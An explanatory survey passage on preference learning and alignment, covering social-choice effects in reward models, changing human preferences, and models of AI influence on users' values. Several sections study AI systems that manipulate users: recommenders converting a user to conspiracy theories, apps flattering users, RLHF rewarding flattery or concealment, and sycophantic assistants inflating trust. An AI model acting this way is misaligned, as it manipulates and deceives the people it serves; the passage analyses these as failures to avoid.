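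With more than two options, the result depends on a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each option by the average probability that it beats another option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their Borda counts if raters compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that also covers unequal sampling. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the option with the higher actual rate must have the higher score. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO produces the same order.

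Suppose someone asks an assistant whether her business plan is any good, and the candidates are a blunt answer (A), a tactful one (B) and a vague one (C). Of the raters, 60% rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each answer's score is the sum of its win rates against the other two. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so it scores 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it scores 1.4, the highest of the three. If the developer leaves out the vague answer, A beats B by 60 to 40 and scores highest, even though no rater has changed their opinion of either answer.

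Making the vague answer rarer is enough to put the blunt answer first. If the answers to be compared are drawn at random from a pool, the tactful answer comes first only when more than 20% of the pool is vague. A language model asked for ten answers might produce five blunt ones in different words, four tactful ones and one vague one, and the blunt answer would come first. If it produced three blunt, three tactful and four vague answers, the tactful answer would come first. Halpern and colleagues warn that such near-duplicates are normal in generated text, and that their number reflects how the developer sampled the answers as much as what people prefer.

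Other seemingly technical choices have the same effect. Many developers replace a split vote with the majority's verdict before they fit the model. Halpern and colleagues show that this changes the rule to one that counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. The blunt answer wins two and the tactful one wins one, so the blunt answer comes first. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like the blunt answer pretend to like the tactful one least, the tactful answer's total falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and the blunt answer wins.

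It is debatable whether the Borda count gives a bad result here. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) objects that it can reject an option that would beat every other one head to head, such as the blunt answer, and that it can smooth away rare but important preferences of a minority. But nobody ranks the tactful answer last, and Halpern and colleagues note that the rule tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. The more general problem is that if a developer hasn't thought about which answers to compare, the choice between them depends on the sampling.

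Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove when a preference model can recover the ranking by average benefit. It can if the hidden differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind on every option. This is plausible when raters merely vary in how carefully they read. It fails for the Pell Grant, where the differences are much larger for one option than for the others. They go on to prove that no method that outputs a single score for each option can always recover the right ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which option a person prefers and omits how much she cares. (The paper also proposes a model that outputs a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows.)

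Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit can be lost this way. They assume that each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula according to her own values, which run from 0 to 1, with the reliability β from the Boltzmann rule. At β = 5, she picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time, and if each user supplies one comparison, every possible method obtains less than 40% of the best achievable average on some population. For large β, the worst case for ordinary feedback training is at least about twice as bad as the unavoidable loss. If training also limits how far the model can move from its starting point, the worst case can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit at all if the developer draws the two answers in a pair in a correlated way. A different method, which looks for a policy that no other permitted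 policy beats on average in direct comparisons, keeps the loss close to the unavoidable minimum. Like the coverage bound, these figures describe the least favourable population, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how close real users come to it.

### Assumptions that would justify relying on the model

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask what must be true for a preference model to predict choices absent from its data. They treat the prompt and the two answers like the drug in a medical trial. The model has data on how people responded to the pairs they saw, and must predict how they would have responded to others. Three assumptions are enough for this. Consistency means that a recorded choice is the one the person would make when given that prompt and those answers. Unconfoundedness means that who does the judging is unrelated to what they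 judge. Positivity means that every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

The second often fails when people rate answers to their own questions. For example, doctors ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A model trained without data on who is judging may learn to favour jargon in medical answers, and then use it with a frightened patient. Assigning prompts to raters at random prevents this, provided the raters represent the people who will use the system. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts, which weakens the link between asking and judging but does not record the customers' own preferences.

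Positivity cannot hold for language, since most possible prompts and answers will never appear in any data set. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions. The first is that a limited set of text features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, determines how much people value an answer. The second is that every combination of those features can appear in the data. This is a coverage condition like that of Tang and colleagues, applied to features. It fails if, for example, answers about work are always formal, because it is then impossible to tell from the data whether people like the formality or merely expect it at work.

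They tested this with answers that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated artificial preferences that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. They then tested the models on familiar data, which resembled the training data, and on changed data, where one score tended to be high when the other was low. When the scores were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3% on familiar data and 64.5% on changed data. At a correlation of 0.9, it was 67.6% and 57.8%. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have seen a difference of just 1.7 percentage points. The correlation in the full data set was 0.63, so the problem is not confined to extreme cases.

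In a second test, some simulated raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, models given each rater's aim still scored just under 55% on the other kind, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the groups saw more of each other's prompts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. When some of them fail, a model is no longer guaranteed to generalise well, but it still may, particularly if its data come from several different settings.

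None of these guarantees allows for people changing their minds. Halpern and colleagues list three directions in which a preference model has to generalise, namely to new answers, new prompts and new people, and later times are not among them. The coverage bound can be extended to include them. A model can be wrong about a person's present choice only if it was wrong about her earlier choice or her choice has changed, so

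error in use ≤ W × error in training + share of choices that have changed

Wider sampling can reduce W, and better fitting can reduce the training error. But if people have changed their minds about one comparison in ten, a model that fitted their earlier choices perfectly is now wrong about exactly that tenth, however much of the old data it was trained on.

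## Formal and philosophical arguments about preferences that change

Calling the old model wrong about that tenth assumes that people's later choices are the ones that count. This is usually reasonable, but less so if the AI system itself caused the change or if the person had asked in advance for help in resisting it. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of such cases. Philosophers have long argued about which judgement should count when a person's judgement changes.

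### A model in which the system can change the person

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The reward function R that scores each step never changes.

The dynamic reward Markov decision process of Carroll and colleagues adds the person's cognitive state, written θ. This covers everything that affects how she would judge the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. An action can change θ as well as s, and each θ has its own reward function, so the same action has as many scores as there are states of mind she could be in. (The reward function for a given θ is whatever the best available method would infer about her judgements while she was in that state. A bad mood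 can therefore count as a change of reward function.)

In the earlier example of the recommender system, Bob has two cognitive states, believer and non-believer. He gives the system's two actions these scores:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a non-believer | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Each row covers every step, including those at which Bob has changed his mind. As a non-believer, he gives −100 to seeing the material even at steps when he would believe it. The best policy is never to show it under the first row and always to show it under the second. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. A programmer could treat Bob's outlook as a fact about the world and use an ordinary decision process, but would still have to decide which row to use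 to score each step.

### Converting Bob

One option is to score each step by Bob's reaction at the time. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks do roughly this, since a click reflects the user's outlook when he makes it. Suppose Bob starts as a non-believer and the system plans n steps ahead. Leaving him alone scores 10 × n. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the others, for a total of 100 × n − 200. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100).

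According to Carroll and colleagues, these numbers would mean that Bob is better off as a believer only if scores from different states of mind are on the same scale and the value of a life is the sum of its moments. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Bob also couldn't protect himself by objecting more strongly. If the non-believer lowered his score from −100 to −10,000, the believer could raise his own to match, and so on.

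They also construct a case in which this way of scoring overrides a preference the person holds in every state of mind. Their numbers would fit an app that can flatter its user or leave her alone. In her ordinary mood she gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to flattery. Once flattered, she gives everything 20 points more, so she still prefers being left alone, by 25 to 20. A system that maximises the sum of her scores as they occur will nevertheless flatter her at every step except the last, because she scores everything higher once flattered.

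### Reward lock-in and the limits of retraining

A designer might try to remove the incentive to convert Bob by learning his preferences at the start and using them to score every later step. This is one way to read the usual procedure of fitting a reward model and then training against it. Inverse reinforcement learning also fits the description if people's preferences stay the same while they supply the data. If Bob starts as a non-believer, this method protects him, because each showing would lower the score by 100 and so the system never shows him the material.

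If Bob starts as a believer, the result is reward lock-in, which persists even if he later stops believing, perhaps after a long talk with his sister. He now gives −100 to seeing more of the material, but the system still uses the believer's scores, so it shows him more and he believes again. This happens even though the system's objective doesn't mention his beliefs.

In other cases the system gains by preventing a person's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a person play *Overcooked*, a cooking video game. At first the player likes only delivering finished dishes, but doing any task makes her like it more. If she put a single onion in a pot, the weight she gives to that task would rise from 0 to a half, and she would start to prefer a different way of dividing the work. A robot that maximises her initial preferences therefore does best by blocking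 her from the onions so that her preferences stay the same, even when using an onion would raise the score.

Bob the believer will always ask for more of the same, so retraining can help only if the company asks for his preferences during a lapse. Suppose that Bob has a 5% chance of ceasing to believe on any day, and that the system wins him back the next day. He is then a non-believer on about one day in 21. A company that asks once a month will catch a lapse about once in 21 months, and in the other months he will say he likes what he sees. A company that asks every day will catch his first lapse, after 20 days on average, and its system will then leave him alone. Asking more often doesn't help if he never lapses.

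It might help to collect the new judgements from people who have spent some time away from the system. A single step away would be enough for Bob, because in the model he recovers as soon as the material stops. Real people may take much longer, or may never return to their earlier outlook.

### The poet

Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead him to lose them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates every further step −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant's best policy is to turn him into a poet and encourage him to remain one indefinitely, even though he no longer has the ambition. The policy would be the same if he rated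 each step −1,000, because the objective leaves out how he feels later.

A similar thing happens to a man who wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his target. An assistant can get him to drink two by frightening him about dehydration until he raises his target to three. His earlier self would be fully satisfied with that outcome, but he is now anxious and disappointed, and rates it −5.

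Derek is a harder case than Bob because he has made no mistake about poetry. He knew it might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. Many people would admire a friend who helped him start, but they would object if the friend kept pushing after he wanted to stop.

### Longer and shorter plans

When the recommender system scores Bob's reactions as they occur, it converts him only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Shortening its planning horizon, the number of future steps it considers, therefore seems like a way to prevent this. A system with a short horizon cannot discover forms of influence that take many steps, and it has less time to make up for any score it loses by using quicker ones.

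Carroll and colleagues prove the converse for settings with two states of mind and no randomness. If the change is permanent, and the person's average score per step is higher afterwards than the system could achieve without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause it. Any score lost in causing the change is finite, so the higher average makes up for it over a long enough plan.

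A short horizon has its own dangers. Clickbait gets a good reaction immediately but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead will serve it to any user who is not yet disillusioned, because the distrust develops after that step. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also let a system find strategies that take longer to work, such as getting its users addicted.

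Influence can even be optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one example, leaving a person alone gives the system a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, with the reward falling by 1 at each later step. Over five steps, influence gives a total of 4 and leaving her alone gives 5, so the system leaves her alone. Over six steps, influence gives more, 10 compared with 6. It still gives more over fifteen steps, 19 compared with 15, but less over sixteen, 15 compared with 16. A designer would have to know these rewards to choose a safe horizon, and another kind of influence on the same person might be optimal at exactly the horizons where this one is not.

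It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Some recommender systems choose one video at a time, picking whichever they predict will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system, though it looks short-sighted, will end up with the policy that is best over the whole session if its predictions are accurate enough and the company keeps retraining it on the results of its own recommendations.

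### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose scores count. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, who starts as a non-believer, and for Derek, who has not yet started on poetry.

| Objective | Scores that count | Bob | Derek | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Favours turning people into versions of themselves who give higher scores |
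| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Convert him | Push him into poetry | Ignores what the earlier person wanted, so manipulation can pay even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Reward lock-in if he starts as a believer, and possible misery later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Gives up on improving how people would develop anyway, and can still push them |
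| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the present step, with no planning | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to pick, and the system may still push the person away from the state picked |
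| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | May allow only doing nothing |

Existing methods match these objectives only roughly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because a rater judges an answer after reading all of it, so a model can score well by flattering her or hiding information from her. If each reply counts as a single step, the same method resembles myopic reward. These comparisons assume, among other things, that the system can detect the person's state of mind. If it can't, the reward model blends the judgements of many people in many moods, and Carroll and colleagues think such a blend is unlikely to strike the right balance.

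The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is their own proposal. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system, then chooses an accepted policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This sometimes allows the system to act. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations.

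It may also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all use it as their baseline, but a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Their most general argument uses the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she would be tired again. Bob's numbers are the same. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender system should leave Bob alone must be relying on something other than these numbers, so no objective that uses only the numbers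 can be right in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete because it omits whatever distinguishes Diana from Bob, but they doubt that anyone could write down and measure everything relevant for a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

These cases are all small and invented. They are enough to prove that each objective can fail, but not to estimate how often it would. In the model, the system also has complete information about which reward functions the person could have and how her state of mind changes. Real systems have to learn this, so they face the same problem with less information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe the shifting preferences of a whole society, but they do not develop the idea.

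### Which self should decide

Philosophers came to the problem through the choices people make for themselves. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains it in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. Whether he should take an umbrella on a walk depends on how likely rain is and how much he values staying dry and having his hands free. Deciding whether to become a parent is harder, because having a child would probably change what he values. He could decide using the values he has now or the ones he would have afterwards, and these may lead to different choices.

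Parfit considered whether a person could judge her life as a whole, from no particular point in time. He thought this impossible in practice, because she always judges at some particular time. He also described a "present-aim theory", on which it is rational to follow one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues see this as close to initial reward. However, a person who follows her present aims can follow different ones tomorrow if her aims change. The resemblance therefore holds best for a system that keeps updating to her current preferences. Such a system would leave Bob alone once he had stopped believing.

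L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that there is no rational basis for choosing an experience that will change who one is, partly because nobody can know beforehand what it will be like. An AI system with data on thousands of new parents might be able to predict how a particular person would feel about parenthood, but it would still have to decide whether to go by that person's feelings before or after becoming a parent.

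Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later proposed a practical test for nudges. A nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. This is similar to final reward, and it gives the answer most people would want for Diana, who is glad of the nudge once she has energy. But Bob is equally glad once he is a believer. Pettigrew pointed out that manipulation can pass the test for this reason, and suggested requiring the person's approval both before and after. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long series of actions.

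Bob's conversion fails Pettigrew's test, but Diana's nudge seems to fail it too, since she does not want it while she is tired. Pettigrew partly answers this by asking for the person's judgement all things considered, in which she already gives some weight to her other selves. A tired Diana may not want to exercise but still agree that the trainer ought to make her.

In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that people choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. A simplified version for Bob has two selves and ten steps. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout is worth −1,000 to the non-believer and 1,000 to the believer, and doing nothing is worth 100 and −1,000. If the non-believer's weight is w and the believer's is 1 − w, the averages are

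showing: 1,000 − 2,000 × w

doing nothing: 1,100 × w − 1,000

Doing nothing wins if w is above about 0.65, so the result depends on the weights. The second half of the book is about how to set them. The same weights applied to Diana's tired and energised selves would leave her on the couch, so a system would need a reason to weight her selves differently from Bob's. Paul was not convinced by Pettigrew's framework. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward, but warn that someone who sets reasonable weights afresh at each decision could still end up with an inconsistent plan.

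Coherent extrapolated volition, an idea Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but for a single person it amounts to a privileged reward, based on a self who has never existed. It would probably match the wishes of Bob the non-believer, since a better-informed Bob would be harder to fool. But nobody can interview the better-informed Bob, so a system would have to work out his wishes from the real Bob's behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what someone wants. There may also be several reasonable ways to improve Bob, each leading to different wishes.

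Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends and relatives whose preferences change, mostly in ways everyone considers acceptable, without any agreed theory of how to do it. Carroll and colleagues think AI assistants might do this too, even if no policy is best.

### When earlier values deserve protection

People sometimes ask a system to hold them to their earlier values, which complicates any rule against doing so. For example, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget about that and order her some fast food. If the assistant refuses, it enforces an earlier value against her present wishes, which looks like lock-in. But she made the arrangement herself, for moments like this one. Economists call such arrangements commitment devices.

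Suppose instead that the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's later satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request. An assistant that kept to her initial preferences would have protected her, as it would protect Bob if he started as a non-believer. The harm in freezing people's values therefore depends on what would otherwise have changed them, and on whether people can still undo the freeze after thinking it over.

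A waiting period would help with some of these cases. If Alice still wants to drop her rule the next morning, when she is not hungry, she has more likely changed her mind than given in to temptation. But waiting is a poor defence against manipulation, whose effects can last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people's moral judgements shifted after short conversations with a chatbot, and the shift persisted for 14 days.

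Influence can also be welcome. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies deliberately shape people's preferences, for instance through moral education and efforts to stop people smoking, and see this as part of their responsibility. Kanwal and Tran consider it unrealistic to keep AI systems from influencing preferences, and propose limits on how systems do so. One limit is that a system should not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and her longer-term commitments. This limit would support Alice's original rule. Another is that when the person looks back at the end, she should still endorse what happened.

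Requiring that people look back with approval has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the believer would endorse his own conversion. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation, which could rule out such a case, but a system can apply that limit only if someone has defined how manipulation differs from acceptable influence.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann attempts this in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of forum posts. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Reward lock-in can prevent legitimate changes, and Bob's conversion can be an illegitimate one. Ammann judges legitimacy by how a change comes about rather than by whether the new values are better, because the change also alters the standard the person would use to judge them.

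Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste itself cannot be the problem in Elsa's case. Ammann thinks the difference is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system supplies a stream of jazz videos. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because Finley was not coerced but did not set out to change either, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use that is hard to stop.

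This criterion could distinguish Diana from Bob, although their scores don't reflect who asked for the change or who can stop it. If Diana hired the trainer and can dismiss it whenever she likes, the change is largely her own doing, even if she complains about each nudge. Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs, and in the model only the system can stop the exposure.

One reader of the posts objected that people absorb the values of every new social group they join, mostly without deciding to, and that this is fine. If undirected changes are suspect, the reader argued, so is much of ordinary life. The same reader doubted that voluntary choice is enough to make a change legitimate. For example, a person might be offered a million dollars for each pill she takes that makes her 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes her more willing to take the next, so she could freely choose every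 step and become someone she would once have found appalling. She could sign an agreement that restricts her future self, but that self may object to it, as Alice does.

Another reader argued that a change can be acceptable even if the person cannot stop it halfway, just as it may be dangerous to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument and conceded that her criterion would rule out some changes that look good from many points of view, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. But she thought that abandoning the criterion would risk much worse. She offers it as a starting point, allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and wants to test it on parenting and education. Those cases will be difficult because small children direct very little of their own upbringing.

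*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) instead contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical inquiry in the Socratic tradition. It describes such inquiry as the only general method so far for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. This seems too narrow to cover Daniel's case, since he changed his mind by listening to music.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives working rules for deciding whether an AI system has distorted a user's values in a conversation. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents her own values. It also accepts changes that come from correcting a factual mistake. The rule about facts would help with Bob, because his new outlook rests on false claims. Feeling that a view is one's own is weaker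 evidence, since Bob would say the same about his conspiracy theories.

Developers need some rule of this kind even for routine retraining. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests weighting people's earlier and later answers differently if their preferences have legitimately changed, and using methods that tolerate noise if their answers merely fluctuate. To choose between these, a developer has to know why the answers changed. A record of choices shows only that Bob used to avoid conspiracy theories and now clicks on them, and it would look the same if good evidence had persuaded him.

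## Models and simulations of AI systems and users influencing each other

Carroll and colleagues' examples mostly involve one person and a system that already has full information about how that person could change. An assistant that keeps learning from its user while influencing them may behave differently, and so may a society in which everyone has such an assistant. Researchers can't run a decades-long experiment on a real society, so they use opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they influence one another.

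These models usually treat an opinion as a number. In the simplest, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with an average of the opinions she listens to, including her own. Three friends who start at 0, 0 and 0.9 and listen to everyone equally all end up at 0.3. In the later Friedkin–Johnsen model, people also stay partly attached to their starting opinions. If each friend gives her starting opinion a weight of 0.3, they settle at 0.21, 0.21 and 0.48, so some disagreement remains. According to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), experiments on people and real-world data support the Friedkin–Johnsen model. That evidence covers people influencing each other, not the terms researchers have since added for AI.

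### An assistant that lags behind its user

In July 2026 Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, put their formula for an assistant's running estimate M of its user's values V into a larger model. A third quantity, E, stands for the values that would serve the user best in present conditions. Suppose V is how much she thinks grown children owe their parents. As the population ages, E moves, and she gradually follows it as she learns from experience. Meanwhile the assistant pulls her towards its own estimate:

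V(next) = V + w × (E − V) + α × (M − V)

Here w is the user's learning rate and α is the strength of the assistant's influence. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they reason that people trust an assistant more, and so let it influence them more, if it sticks closely to its picture of them. The full model adds random exploration and a pull towards the user's friends.

Suppose that E moves by v at every step, always in the same direction. After a while V and M also move by v per step, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant's estimate moves by λ × (V − M), where λ is its learning rate, so it must trail the user by v / λ. The user moves by w × (E − V), minus the assistant's pull of α × v / λ. Setting this equal to v gives her lag:

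E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

The paper's default settings are v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. Without the assistant's influence, the user would trail the environment by 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04. The assistant's influence doubles this lag to 0.08, and the assistant's estimate trails the environment by 0.10. Raising the assistant's learning rate, α, to 0.5 cuts the user's lag to 0.048, because the estimate that pulls her back is then more recent.

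At the default drift, a lag of 0.04 equals 20 steps of change, and a lag of 0.08 equals 40. The table gives the lag for several settings, with the user's learning rate held at 0.05. Its last column gives the time a user would take, under the same equations, to cover half the distance to E's new value after E jumps once and then stays constant.

| Influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Lag under steady drift, in steps | Steps to make up half of a sudden jump |
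|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

A step in the model has no fixed length, so these figures can be used to compare designs but not to forecast delays in years. The loss of utility from the lag can also be small. A lag of 0.08 lowers the user's own utility only from 0.997 to 0.987, on a scale from 0 to 1.

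### Shocks, trust and flattery

To study sudden change, Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with values in 60 dimensions. They moved E by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer with stronger influence, and was much slower when influence was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1.

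In another run, Tomašev and colleagues applied a shock of 1.5 at step 30 and ended the simulation at step 150. The population with an influence of 0.1 soon recovered, while the one with an influence of 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum. They describe the second population as trapped and connect the result to value lock-in. However, they also prove that in their basic model every such displacement eventually dies away for any positive settings. At the default learning rates, a population with an influence of 0.5 would still have over a third of the distance to go after 120 steps, but it would keep moving towards the new optimum.

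Users in the model go on relying on assistants that are out of date. The chance that a user delegates a task to her assistant is

exp(−5 × (V − M)²)

so it falls only when she and the assistant disagree. At the default settings they are 0.02 apart, and she uses it 99.8% of the time, although both are behind the times. Strong influence keeps them close together, so use stays high after a shock too. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

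A sycophantic assistant, which flatters its user and agrees with her, can also hide a real disagreement. The model represents this by multiplying the 5 in the formula by 1 − s, where s measures sycophancy. If the assistant learns at a rate of only 0.01, it ends up 0.2 away from its user, who then uses it 82% of the time. With s = 0.9, this rises to 98%. But the equation for V does not include how often she uses the assistant, so sycophancy leads her to delegate more tasks to an outdated assistant without changing her values any further. The equation also implies, implausibly, that the assistant would influence her values just as strongly if she stopped using it altogether.

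### What the model builds in

The backward pull is an assumption, which Tomašev and colleagues support with experiments in which AI systems shifted people's views on policy or weakened their belief in conspiracy theories. Those experiments show that AI can influence people, but they moved towards whatever the system argued for, and the conspiracy theorists moved away from their past views. An assistant might also tell its user about changed conditions. If this raised her learning rate from 0.05 to 0.1, her lag at the default settings would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, the same as with no assistant. The paper considers AI as a source of information, but only as a filter that hides the environment from the user.

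The model also assumes that there is a best set of values to adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an assistant anchored to earlier values could then protect people. But the lag formula doesn't require E to be good. If E is only where people would have moved on their own, an assistant with a backward pull still delays them, which may help or harm them.

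The assumption of steady drift matters more for the size of the effect. In most of the simulations E moves at random, so many of its steps cancel out. If we ignore the user's own random exploration, she would typically stay within 0.01 of E without an assistant, whereas the formula gives 0.04.

The paper also warns of "normative mode collapse", in which distinct groups converge on one set of values that may suit none of them. For example, if two connected groups have best values of +1 and −1, and the social pull between them is as strong as the users' own learning, they settle at +0.33 and −0.33. The assistants don't contribute to this because, once conditions stop changing, each one comes to match its user's values and its pull disappears.

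In an extension of the model, the assistant has fixed values from its developer, so M is pulled towards a constant, C, as well as towards the user. With C at 0, equally strong pulls and default settings otherwise, two groups that never meet and have best values of +1 and −1 settle at +0.5 and −0.5. They stay there for as long as the developer keeps C. This version comes closest in the paper to collective lock-in, but it depends on a document that the developer could revise.

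### The trust threshold

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop from which a population does not recover. As an example of the model, suppose 100 users want to find out how many hours of sleep adults need. At each step, every user makes her own noisy observation and consults an AI adviser that has learned from what all the users believe. The users do not talk to each other.

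The AI and the users combine beliefs by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to beliefs held with more confidence. Each also multiplies the others' stated confidence by a trust weight. The AI gives each user the weight a, and each user gives the AI the weight b. At b = 1, a user gives the AI's stated confidence the same weight as her own, and at b = 0.1 she counts it at a tenth of its value.

The trouble comes from counting evidence twice. A user concludes that adults need eight hours, and the AI takes this into account. When she consults it, she hears her own opinion again, mixed with everyone else's, and takes it as independent support. She becomes more confident, the AI learns from her increased confidence, and the evidence goes round again. On each trip its weight is multiplied by

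number of users × a × b

If this product is 0.5, a piece of evidence eventually counts twice (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). People are overconfident, but new observations still matter and the group reaches the truth. If the product is above 1, old evidence gains weight on every trip. With 100 users and both trust weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after ten trips the first observations count for nearly seven times their original weight. New observations start at their ordinary weight, so they never catch up with the older ones.

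Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so beliefs still approach the truth, though with too much confidence. Any increase in trust on either side from there leads to collective lock-in. The lock-in result also holds if trust differs between users and changes slowly, as long as the sum of the products for individual users stays above 1 by some margin.

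The theorem shows that the group will not settle on exactly the right value, but not how far off it will be. In the sleep example, if single observations are typically wrong by an hour and both trust weights are 0.11, the group typically settles within two minutes of the truth, because the independent errors of 100 people mostly cancel out before the belief becomes fixed. The outcome is much worse if the early observations share a bias, since nothing later will remove it. It is also worse if the right answer changes. After 50 steps, a new observation has less than 1% of the influence that a first one had, so the group would go on believing what was true at the start.

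Qiu and colleagues think the threshold is easy to cross when there are many users, but that depends on whether the AI adds up its users' evidence or averages it. With averaging, a is 1/100 for 100 users, the product equals b, and lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about people, who may learn less from a poll of five million strangers than from a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the AI acquires without its users.

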